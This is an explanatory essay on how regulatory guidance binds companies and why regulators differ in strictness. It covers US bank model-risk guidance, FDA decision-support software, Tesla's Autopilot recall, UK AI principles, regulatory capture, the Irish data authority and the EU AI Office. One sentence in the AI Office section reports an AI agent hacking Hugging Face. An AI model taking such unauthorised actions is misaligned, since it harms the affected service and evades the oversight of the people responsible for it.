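Inspectors often use guidance as a checklist. In 2011, US bank supervisors published guidance on managing the risks of mathematical models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, later turned it into a handbook for its examiners, *Model Risk Management* (2021). Examination procedures and a questionnaire fill about half of its roughly 100 pages. A bank that will see the same examiners again next year has little to gain from replying that a question has no legal basis. Examiners can also apply this pressure in conversation. One complaint at a 2019 US Senate hearing was that supervisors' verbal "recommendations" to banks were inappropriate given the supervisors' "tremendous power".

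A company that needs a regulator's permission has even less freedom to depart from guidance. The maker of a new medical device often can't sell it until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears it. If FDA guidance describes a certain kind of study, the maker is allowed to offer different evidence. But a reviewer who isn't convinced can ask for more, and a few months of delay may cost the maker more than the study would have.

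Courts can give guidance more force than the regulator claimed for it. When someone sues over an injury, a judge or jury may treat official guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done. A company that followed it can still lose, but one that ignored it will have to explain why. Judges have also relied on guidance to interpret statutes. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court gave "great deference" to an agency's guidelines on job tests. *Loper Bright* (2024) limited this use of guidance by requiring federal judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, so an agency's reading now has to persuade them.

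Finally, companies copy guidance into contracts. A bank that expects its supervisor to ask about its credit model will probably require the software's supplier, by contract, to hand over test results. The supplier is then legally bound to provide them, even though no bank supervisor has contacted it.

When a regulator withdraws guidance, these pressures fade at different speeds. Inspectors may stop asking about it within weeks, while a supply contract that requires compliance lasts until it expires. The statute behind the guidance stays the same, so a company that stops following the guidance may still be breaking the law. If only the regulator can enforce that law and it has announced that it won't, the duty has more or less disappeared in practice.

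### Health software that the FDA leaves alone

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions from the FDA's rules on medical devices. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) set out the conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
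- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It gives a health professional recommendations, or support for them, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA decides how to read these conditions. In its 2022 guidance, it took "recommendations" to mean more than one, so software that offered a single answer counted as a device. The law firm Frier Levitt reports the common criticism that this made developers invent choices where medical guidelines pointed to one best option. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), other critics, including the chair of the Senate's health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions that weren't in the statute.

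The FDA defended its approach in January 2025, when it rejected a petition against the guidance. A year later it loosened some of the same positions, as the National Law Review points out, although Congress hadn't amended the exemption. The FDA issued the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 6 January. Under it, the agency "intends to exercise enforcement discretion" towards software that gives one recommendation when only one is "clinically appropriate", if the software meets the other conditions.

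Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* summarises an example of what now counts as a regulated device. Software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results can stay outside the device rules. It becomes a regulated device if the developer adds an unvalidated input or makes it predict an imminent event. So urgency can still bring software under the rules, even though the FDA removed a phrase about "time-critical decision making" from its list of disqualifying features.

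The difference between an exemption and enforcement discretion matters to developers. The FDA can't apply the device rules to software that Congress exempted. It still considers software under enforcement discretion to be a device, and has only announced that it doesn't intend to enforce the rules. It can change that policy by publishing another document. Under *Heckler v. Chaney*, patients who think the new policy is too lenient will find it hard to challenge in court.

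The new policy also leaves a lot to guesswork because, as Arnold & Porter note, the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". Suppose a developer sells a tool that names one antibiotic for a given infection. In 2025, the developer could have added a second, unsuitable antibiotic or sought clearance. Now it can leave out the second drug, but if specialists disagree about whether the first is the only reasonable choice, the developer may have lost the FDA's protection without noticing.

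The next day, the FDA withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. This could make approval harder for a product that is still a device, because its developer must still convince the FDA that it works but has less published guidance on how to do so.

### What happened to the bank guidance of 2011

The guidance behind the OCC's handbook is the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7 after the Federal Reserve's number for it. It covered almost any quantitative method that turns data into estimates, from credit scoring to fraud detection. Its central idea is "effective challenge", meaning that informed people who didn't build a model should examine it and have enough influence to get it changed. The supervisors wanted independent reviewers because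 employees who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

Under the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 guidance, all banks "should ensure" that their policies are consistent with its principles and "supervisory expectations". A lawyer could argue that "should", unlike "must", doesn't create an obligation. In 2019 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, so the Federal Reserve had to submit it to Congress for review. That opinion concerned agencies' duties to Congress and didn't settle whether a bank could safely ignore the guidance.

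House Republicans argued in 2025 that examiners had treated the guidance as binding and demanded burdensome validation even for low-risk processes that weren't models, according to FindKnowDo's *House Republicans Urge Rescission of Four Banking Guidance Documents*. They wanted lighter regulation, but the OCC had already conceded part of their complaint. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that the agency had to clarify that small banks didn't need to validate their models every year, and that examiners wouldn't criticise them for validation frequency alone. Some banks or examiners had evidently been applying a stricter rule than the agencies thought they had written.

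On 17 April 2026 the supervisors replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and most of the older advice, but it is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank that doesn't follow it "will not" face supervisory criticism for that, although a footnote says supervisors may still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. The OCC withdrew its examiners' handbook the same day (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

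The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, then limited when their examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a criticism that the bank must deal with and examiners' usual formal tool for addressing a weakness. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) describes the rule, which took effect on 2 November. Examiners can issue one only if the bank has broken a banking law, or if it has departed from prudent practice in a way that has materially harmed its finances or could reasonably be expected to harm them or the deposit insurance fund.

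A national bank with $50 billion in assets might approve car loans using a statistical model that nobody has checked for three years. In 2021, an OCC examiner working through the questionnaire would have found the gap and could have demanded a fix. Today the examiner also has to explain how the gap could do material damage. That may be easy if car loans are half of the bank's lending. If they are 1 percent, the examiner can probably make only a "supervisory observation", which lets the bank decide whether to fix the gap. In practice, the bank's obligation to validate its models has therefore weakened most for the less important ones, even though a faulty one could still lead the bank to wrongly reject many loan applicants.

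When guidance becomes an obligation also depends on who supervises the bank. The Federal Reserve isn't part of the new rule, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that state examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

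### The return of the checklist

The April guidance doesn't cover generative AI (such as chatbots) or AI agents because both are new and changing quickly. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the hardest problems themselves. By June, examiners were still asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said regulators were stepping up their efforts.

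On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for judging generative AI and agents. It calls these systems "super intelligence", following a recent presidential order. The framework's sixteen components include testing, cybersecurity, suppliers and human control. The OCC recommends looking at what could go wrong rather than at how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

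Almost every sentence in the OCC's framework about what a bank might do uses "may" or "could". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) tells clients that the framework creates no requirements or supervisory expectations, but shows what examiners may consider. A cautious bank will probably prepare an answer for each of the framework's sixteen components. If so, the OCC will have brought back much of the checklist it withdrew less than seven months earlier.

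Examiners can now do less about an unsatisfactory answer. American Action Forum thinks the new limits may remain "largely theoretical" unless habits inside the agencies change. But in Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asks regulators to drop the limits because they could delay the oversight needed to keep pace with AI. That worry is reasonable, particularly for security, because an examiner may see a weakness long before anyone can show that it threatens a bank's finances.

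### An "unreasonable risk" in Tesla's Autopilot

American carmakers don't need government approval before they sell a new model, but a 1966 statute requires them to recall vehicles with a defect that poses an "unreasonable risk" of accidents. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) applies that test. In a 2016 enforcement bulletin, it explained that an automated system could fail the test if it didn't adequately allow for foreseeable driver inattention. So a carmaker couldn't escape responsibility just by telling drivers to watch the road.

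Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after several Teslas using driver assistance hit vehicles at emergency scenes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. In its defect report, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The recall therefore worked rather like a settlement, and no court decided whether the risk had been unreasonable.

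The remedy was a software update sent over the internet. It made warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention, particularly away from motorways, and suspended Autopilot's steering feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. It didn't remove Autopilot or confine it to the roads Tesla had designed it for.

NHTSA closed its first investigation in April 2024. It had reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part. The same day, it opened a second investigation into whether the remedy had worked, because Teslas with the update had also crashed. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA had not published a conclusion by the end of 2025.

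The case turned a sentence in a bulletin into an expensive duty for Tesla. Other carmakers could learn from it that they need to monitor drivers, but much less about how closely. NHTSA set no maximum time that a driver may look away and no minimum accuracy for detecting it. The second investigation suggests that even Tesla couldn't be sure what was enough after negotiating the remedy with the agency.

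### Five principles for Britain's existing regulators

In March 2023 the British government decided against an AI act and published a white paper asking existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The principles had no statutory force and were addressed to regulators, so a company could not be fined for breaching one. The government considered legally requiring regulators to take the principles into account, but didn't do so at first. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the most powerful models but hadn't introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

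Companies' obligations therefore depended on the laws each regulator already enforced. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, warned Snap in October 2023 that it might have to stop offering its My AI chatbot because Snap had not properly assessed the risks to the privacy of users, including children. Snap produced a more thorough assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty. In February 2024 the ICO ordered the leisure company Serco Leisure to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. It also audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations.

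The ICO could have relied on data protection law in the same way without the white paper. Parliament has since put part of the fifth principle into law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automated decisions about people, but requires companies to tell those affected about significant decisions and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention.

The financial regulators mostly pointed to rules they already had. In April 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) matched the five principles to existing duties, such as the requirement to seek good outcomes for retail customers, and added no rules specific to AI. A committee of MPs criticised this "wait and see" approach in January 2026 and asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year. Such requests are familiar in British finance, where firms had earlier found broad principles hard to follow without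 explanations.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, has been more specific. Since May 2024 it has expected banks approved to calculate capital with internal models to keep a list of their models, have them independently validated and make a senior manager responsible. Its statement covers AI models and resembles the American guidance, SR 11-7, so British banks were adopting much of the American approach two years before American supervisors loosened it.

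### What employers and lenders still had to do

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, published advice on hiring software in 2023 that included the "four-fifths rule". If software passes 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's. That is below four fifths, or 80 percent, so the employer should look for a problem. The EEOC called this a rule of thumb. It also warned that an employer could be liable even if another company had built the software.

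The EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025, days after President Trump returned to office. In April he ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral practices that harm one group more than another. An employer could reasonably conclude that the EEOC was unlikely to pursue it over a biased algorithm.

But the Civil Rights Act hadn't changed. If software screened out many more women than men, the employer still had to show that the screening was related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Employers also still had to make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants. Rejected applicants can bring their own lawsuits after going through the EEOC's complaint process. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed a collective action to proceed over a claim that Workday's screening software disadvantaged applicants over 40, which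 exposed the company to claims from a very large number of people. Workday denies discriminating.

In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew 67 guidance documents, including one from 2022 about credit decisions made by complex algorithms. The CFPB had warned lenders that they couldn't refuse someone credit and then claim their model was too complicated to explain. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation, so it remained in force after the withdrawal. A lender whose model rejected someone for irregular income still had to give that as the reason.

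A lender that stopped explaining its decisions in 2025 would also have been relying on future officials not to sue. The CFPB can sue over some breaches of that statute up to five years later, when another president may have appointed its director. An agency has to go through a slower public process to change the law itself. The CFPB started one in November 2025, when it proposed that its credit regulation no longer allow claims over neutral practices with unequal effects.

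### Where guidance binds most

Guidance has the most force over companies that deal with the same regulator repeatedly. Bank examiners return regularly and remember what the bank told them last time. Carmakers have no equivalent examinations, and seven years passed between NHTSA's bulletin and Tesla's recall.

Guidance has more force when a company needs a licence or approval, because the regulator can withhold or withdraw it without proving that the company broke the law. A British bank that doesn't follow the PRA's guidance on models risks losing permission to use them, which could force it to hold more capital. A developer that needs FDA clearance can't sell its product while it argues about what the guidance means.

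Named technical tests are powerful because anyone can apply them. An employer's lawyer, a rejected applicant and a judge can all calculate a four-fifths ratio in a minute, but nobody can calculate whether a risk is "unreasonable". New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit with much the same calculation, so many employers there still had to do the calculation after the EEOC deleted its advice. But a company given a numerical test may aim for 81 percent, just above the four-fifths threshold, and stop looking for bias.

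Withdrawing guidance therefore probably changes least where people outside the agency can apply the same test and sue. A bank's customers, by contrast, seldom know whether the model that priced their loan has been validated, so when examiners stop asking about validation, there may be no one else to require it.

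## Why are some regulators stricter than others?

Rules require less in practice when a bank examiner stops asking about unchecked models, or when a data protection authority leaves a complaint about a website unanswered for three years. Critics of lenient regulators usually blame industry influence, while the regulators often blame a shortage of staff. Officials may also be lenient because their institution has taught them to regard that as good regulation. The remedy depends on the cause, because more investigators won't make an agency stricter if its leaders prefer not to use them, and an agency with ten employees will still be slow after a ban on hiring lobbyists.

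These explanations overlap. A small agency needs companies to explain their own products, so a lack of staff can increase industry's influence. An agency that believes in persuasion may never ask for more investigators. A single lenient decision is therefore usually consistent with every explanation, and researchers have to compare companies, countries or years to tell them apart.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
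|---|---|---|
| Industry influence | Leniency towards companies with good access to officials, and changes in policy after they lobby | The same leniency towards companies with no access |
| Lack of resources | Few cases and long delays, which improve when the budget grows | Lenient outcomes in cases that staff have already investigated fully |
| Institutional culture | Similar habits across many cases, which survive changes in budget | A sudden change in strictness under the same officials |

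A change of political leadership can also alter strictness without any of these causes, as the Federal Trade Commission's reversal on Rytr suggests.

### How would anyone prove capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The idea owes much to the Chicago economist George Stigler, although he never used the phrase in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler argued that industries usually obtain their own regulation, which then operates mainly for their benefit. He thought companies wanted the state's power to coerce more than its money, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it, while control over entry can keep them out. For example, when Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated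 American airlines, had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Stigler tested his theory on state weight limits for trucks. By the early 1930s every American state had such limits, and trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railroads. If the railroads had influenced the limits, states with short rail journeys should have had the strictest ones. Stigler also expected looser limits where many farmers owned trucks and where the roads were good. The data fitted these predictions, and the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

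This is suggestive, but states with short rail journeys may have had other reasons to keep heavy trucks off their roads. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that researchers have too often worked backwards in this way, from who benefits to who must have been responsible. They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

- what the public interest required, in a form that others could prove wrong
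- that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

Few famous examples of regulatory capture meet the standard for proving it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new railroad commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view as it grew older. Scholars have quoted his letter for decades, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer made a prediction.

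They accept that their standard may miss some real capture because companies seldom write down an intention to harm the public. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but doesn't eliminate them. Weak capture, which they suspect is common, would be a reason to repair an agency but not to abolish it.

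Broad principles make the first test especially hard. On the website ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring the public interest by what a statute was meant to achieve. That works fairly well if the statute requires annual testing, but if it requires "appropriate" safeguards, the official accused of capture also decides what the statute requires. A court or a second regulator that interprets the same law can provide an independent benchmark, but most decisions never reach either.

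Industry can also influence regulators without money or job offers. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks. He calls this cultural capture. In one experiment he cites, players offered more money to people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the researchers had in effect assigned the labels at random. Kwak also describes a visit by staff of the new American consumer finance regulator to a large bank. When a bank executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors, the man replied, "No, I'm one of you," although he worked for the bank's other regulator.

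Cultural capture predicts a bias even among officials who will never work in the industry, so limits on taking industry jobs wouldn't remove it. Cultural capture is also very hard to prove. An official who agrees with a bank may have absorbed its views through social contact, been convinced by its arguments, or both. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that regulatory decisions always have more than enough possible causes to explain them. He still thinks ignoring the problem would be a mistake, because safeguards against bribery don't stop officials from favoring an industry they admire.

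### What do AI companies ask for?

Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked for these kinds of influence in American AI policy in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). In early 2024, they conducted 17 interviews with experts, mostly from government, research and civil society in the United States. They didn't approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

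Agenda-setting, such as presenting regulation as a handicap in a race with China, came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy came up in 13. Influence through academia came up in ten, companies' control of information in nine, and deference to companies' technical or social status in seven. But most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, and none suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak describes for finance.

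Because this study records perceptions, it can't establish how often a lobbying meeting changed a decision, and a group that included company lobbyists might have produced a different list. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they lacked the agreed definition of the public interest that Carpenter and Moss's test requires. Still, people who work on policy see things that don't appear in public records. One former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to challenging the military on its own statistics. An official who has to decide whether a developer's risk threshold is too generous will have the same difficulty.

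The people Wei and colleagues interviewed for their study of regulatory capture said little about enforcement, because nobody was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI yet. Their main example was an older one from an interview with grantmakers at a technology foundation, who described how Facebook had allowed racially targeted housing advertisements. The grantmakers said technology companies had sometimes broken established rules for ten years because enforcers didn't understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act. This sounds more like a shortage of expertise than capture.

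The experts also mostly feared weak rules or none, whereas Stigler had expected companies to seek rules that shut out rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a centralised AI regulator, agrees that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers. Lawyers, teachers' organisations or media companies threatened by AI, it adds, could also press a regulator to be stricter than the public interest requires, so a strict regulator isn't necessarily independent.

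There is plenty of evidence of lobbying on the EU's AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, calculated in October 2025 that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 news articles published around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025, including the final negotiations on the Act, and found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. The most common included claims that regulation stifles innovation and contentious readings of existing laws.

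These numbers measure how hard companies tried, or how often journalists noticed their efforts, but not how much the companies achieved. The study also counts arguments that a sincere official might accept on their merits, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, which may be true of some duties but not others.

In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, lobbied the EU to postpone the AI Act's main duties by two years, both for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. The EU has since moved the rules for standalone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

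The companies clearly intended to change the policy, and it moved in their direction, which meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test. But their letter may not have caused the delay, because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and many governments weren't ready to enforce the rules. It is also debatable whether the delay harmed the public. Finally, legislators changed the written obligation itself, so the delay doesn't show that industry has made the AI Office lenient.

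The drafting of the Code of Practice is closer to enforcement, because officials use the Code to judge whether companies comply. Model providers had dedicated workshops with the experts who wrote it, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained that civil society had much less access. The workshops had a legitimate purpose, since providers would have to carry out the commitments and knew which tests were feasible, but they also gave the regulated companies an extra chance to explain what "state of the art" should mean.

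### A former Meta lobbyist at the Irish authority

Ireland's Data Protection Commission faces the most persistent accusations of capture, and noyb calls it "notoriously pro-business". A common explanation for this reputation, given by Irish solicitor Simon McGarr in RTÉ's *European Commission has 'no powers' to intervene in Sweeney appointment*, is the technology industry's importance to the Irish economy. More than half of Ireland's corporation tax comes from ten corporate groups, several of them American technology companies.

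That explanation isn't quite capture, because Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence that companies worked to get gentle regulation. If an Irish government favoured gentle regulation because it wanted jobs and tax revenue, companies might benefit without having asked for anything.

In September 2025 the government appointed Niamh Sweeney as the authority's third commissioner, which gave the critics a more specific complaint. She had worked for Meta from 2015 to 2021, first as head of public policy for Facebook in Ireland and then as a policy director at WhatsApp, and later for the payments company Stripe. More than 40 organisations and individuals protested, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission*. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission that the appointment process had lacked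 safeguards against conflicts of interest. One of the five selection panel members was a lawyer whose clients included large technology companies, according to Digital Watch's *Former Meta lobbyist’s appointment to Irish data watchdog triggers conflict-of-interest complaint*.

The Irish Department of Justice said it was fully satisfied with the process, and the Commission said it had no power to intervene. *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Sweeney considers scrutiny appropriate and wants more people with industry experience to join regulators. On her first day, she and the other two commissioners agreed that she would stay out of decisions relating to Meta or Stripe and "related matters" from her years there.

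It's unclear whether this promise covers every case about Meta or only those about events before she left in 2021, which would exclude Meta's current AI training. Either way, she can vote on cases about Google, TikTok and X. Kwak's theory would predict some sympathy for those companies too, because someone who spent years in the industry may identify with it generally. But a former lobbyist also knows how companies prepare for a regulator and which of their excuses are weak. The authority may have lacked that knowledge, because it had previously drawn its commissioners from the public sector.

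The appointment can't explain anything the Irish authority did before October 2025, including the drafts in which it proposed much lower fines for Meta's companies than the EDPB later required. The appointment is better evidence of what the Irish government considers acceptable in a regulator.

The Irish authority's best defence is that it has imposed over €4 billion in fines, more than any other authority in Europe. About €1.8 billion of this comes from four decisions against Meta's companies in which the EDPB had demanded a higher fine, or a fine where Ireland had proposed none. But Ireland also fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025 without the EDPB's intervention. These fines are hard to reconcile with strong capture by the technology industry, though weak capture is still possible if cases came too late or covered too little.

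Ireland has collected only about €20 million of the €4 billion in fines, or roughly 0.5 percent. This is mostly not the authority's choice, because under Irish law a court must confirm a fine before the authority can collect it, and 13 of its 15 large decisions are in litigation. Sweeney said that orders to change a product often achieve more than fines. Her examples were Instagram and TikTok, which had to make accounts private by default for users under 18.

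### What would more staff change?

Ireland's history also helps to test the second explanation. The authority had 27 employees in 2014 and now has nearly 300, according to Bracy. Its budget grew from less than €2 million to about €28 million over the ten years to 2024, though that was still less than Meta earned in two hours. The largest fines all came after most of this growth.

The Data Protection Commission is still slow, even with more staff. On 13 November 2026 it announced an €11 million fine in an inquiry it had opened in January 2020 into how Tinder handled users' requests for their data (Data Protection Commission, 2026). A staff shortage may still be part of the reason, because the number of complaints has recently risen by half, and Sweeney suspects that people are using AI to write longer and more complicated ones. Her colleagues are also handling more than 40 active court cases,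 and each large fine creates years of work for lawyers who could otherwise work on other investigations.

Most of Europe's data protection authorities say they need more money. For a 2024 report, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed their staff in all 27 member states and found widespread shortages of people, money and technical expertise. Officials have an interest in reporting shortages, but they also know best how many cases they haven't opened.

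Budgets don't predict strictness well. Slovakia's data protection authority is a fraction of the size of the Dutch one, yet in noyb's figures it fined companies in a far larger share of its cases. The Dutch authority receives far more complaints, and a big case against a multinational takes much more work than a tiny fine for a local firm, but the authorities also seem to choose differently how to use their time. A small authority can fine often if it keeps both the cases and the fines small.

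The AI Office has less freedom to do this, because every provider it supervises under the systemic-risk rules is technically sophisticated and most are rich. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A month later, the Office sent letters to more than 30 providers. If the unit had to check every reply, it would have about one person per company, while also having to test models and investigate the summer's incidents.

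Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is more than four times the size of the evaluation unit, and more than the 140 people who worked in the entire AI Office this year. Pour Demain's number is open to dispute because it is a judgment about future workload, but a slightly lower estimate would still leave a large gap.

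A small staff also limits what officials can find out. After an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned about it from a company's blog post, according to Yicai. A larger office would not necessarily have found out sooner, because the developer controls its own test logs, but it could compare the developer's disclosures with independent test results and keep asking when the answers were vague.

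National governments were slower to prepare. They had until 2 August 2025 to designate authorities for the parts of the AI Act that they enforce, such as most of the rules on high-risk systems. Marcelin (2026) found in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states in March 2026. Some of the other 19 may have chosen an authority that wasn't on the list. But a company in a country with no functioning authority would have had little reason to expect an inspection, whatever its government thought about AI.

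Staff shortages explain why some cases never start or take years to finish, but they are a poor explanation for a lenient result after a full investigation. Ireland's regulator had already investigated WhatsApp when it proposed its low fine, and proposing a larger one would not have required more staff.

### Vague law, active regulators

Culture is harder to measure than budgets, and the best evidence comes from asking people inside companies. For their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Berkeley professors Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed corporate privacy officers in the United States, Germany, Britain, France and Spain to learn what companies did about privacy, rather than what the law required.

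They found the most developed privacy practices in the United States and Germany, which had very different laws. The United States had no general privacy statute, while Germany had one of the oldest traditions of data protection in Europe. In both countries, privacy officers at leading companies held senior positions and influenced product design, and privacy staff worked inside individual business units. In France and Spain, privacy work more often meant complying with legal requirements, such as registering databases with the authority.

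Bamberger and Mulligan attribute this partly to the combination of broad legal duties and active regulators. American privacy officers couldn't look up what the FTC would consider unfair next year, so companies needed someone who followed the agency, understood customers' expectations and had enough authority to change a product. A French or Spanish company could give its list of required formalities to a lawyer. The finding fits the earlier worked example, in which a developer spends more on testing under a moderately vague duty than under a clear one if the regulator is likely enough to act.

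It counts against the assumption that vague laws are weak. It also suggests that frequent fines aren't enough, because Spain's authority was already known for fining often.

Alongside their vague rules, the two leading countries had fairly specific ones that gave people inside and outside companies a reason to pay attention. American states required companies to tell people about data breaches, which made failures public and embarrassing. German law required many companies to appoint an independent data protection officer, and works councils gave employees a say in how their employers used data. The interviews predate the GDPR, and because the researchers chose privacy officers with a reputation as leaders in their field, they can show what good practice looks like in each country but not how common it is.

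Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had broad principles too, and its supervision of the bank Northern Rock failed badly. Northern Rock had grown quickly by borrowing in financial markets to fund mortgages. When those markets froze in the summer of 2007, it couldn't replace that funding. In September, customers queued to withdraw their savings in the first run on a British bank in well over a century. The government nationalised Northern Rock in February 2008.

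The FSA's internal auditors published a review the following month. They found that supervisors hadn't followed up properly on the weaknesses in Northern Rock's business model, that managers hadn't checked the supervisors' work, and that too few people had worked on the bank. The FSA also hadn't fully used the information it already held. It had scheduled the bank's full risk assessments three years apart, the longest gap it allowed, and hadn't given the bank a programme for reducing its risks. Three different heads of department had been responsible for supervising the bank in under three years.

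Differences in resources explain much of why some regulators are stricter than others, but a lack of staff doesn't explain why the FSA gave a fast-growing bank its longest gap between assessments. Somebody must have judged that the bank needed little attention. The auditors also described the bank's supervision as an extreme case, so the FSA had watched other large banks more closely under the same principles.

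Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chair in 2008, partly blamed the earlier assumptions that markets generally correct themselves and that a bank's managers are better placed than regulators to judge its business model, which he described in his 2009 review of the financial crisis. He also told a committee of MPs that politicians had been pressing the FSA to be less intrusive. In a later interview cited by Kwak, he called regulators' tendency to solve problems together with a bank instead of enforcing the rules "cognitive capture".

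Each of these descriptions could be true. Bankers and politicians promoted the idea that light supervision was good for Britain, and officials came to believe it, so they had no reason to hire many more supervisors. One can't cleanly separate influence, culture and resources here, because each helped to produce the others.

American privacy regulation and British financial regulation both required companies to interpret broad principles. Privacy officers in the United States expected the FTC to be interested in their interpretations, while Northern Rock's directors had much less reason to expect that of the FSA. The FSA could be aggressive elsewhere, as when it fined Citigroup for its 2004 bond trades, so its leniency seems to have been a habit of one part of the organisation rather than a result of regulating by principles.

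### Why did Ireland propose no fine for Meta?

In July 2022 the Irish authority circulated a draft decision that found Facebook's transfers of European users' data to the United States unlawful. The draft proposed ordering Meta to suspend the transfers but didn't propose a fine, as The Irish Times' *Meta headline obscures a deeper conflict* (2023) pointed out. Four of the 47 other authorities involved objected, and the EDPB told Ireland to impose a fine. In May 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR penalty so far.

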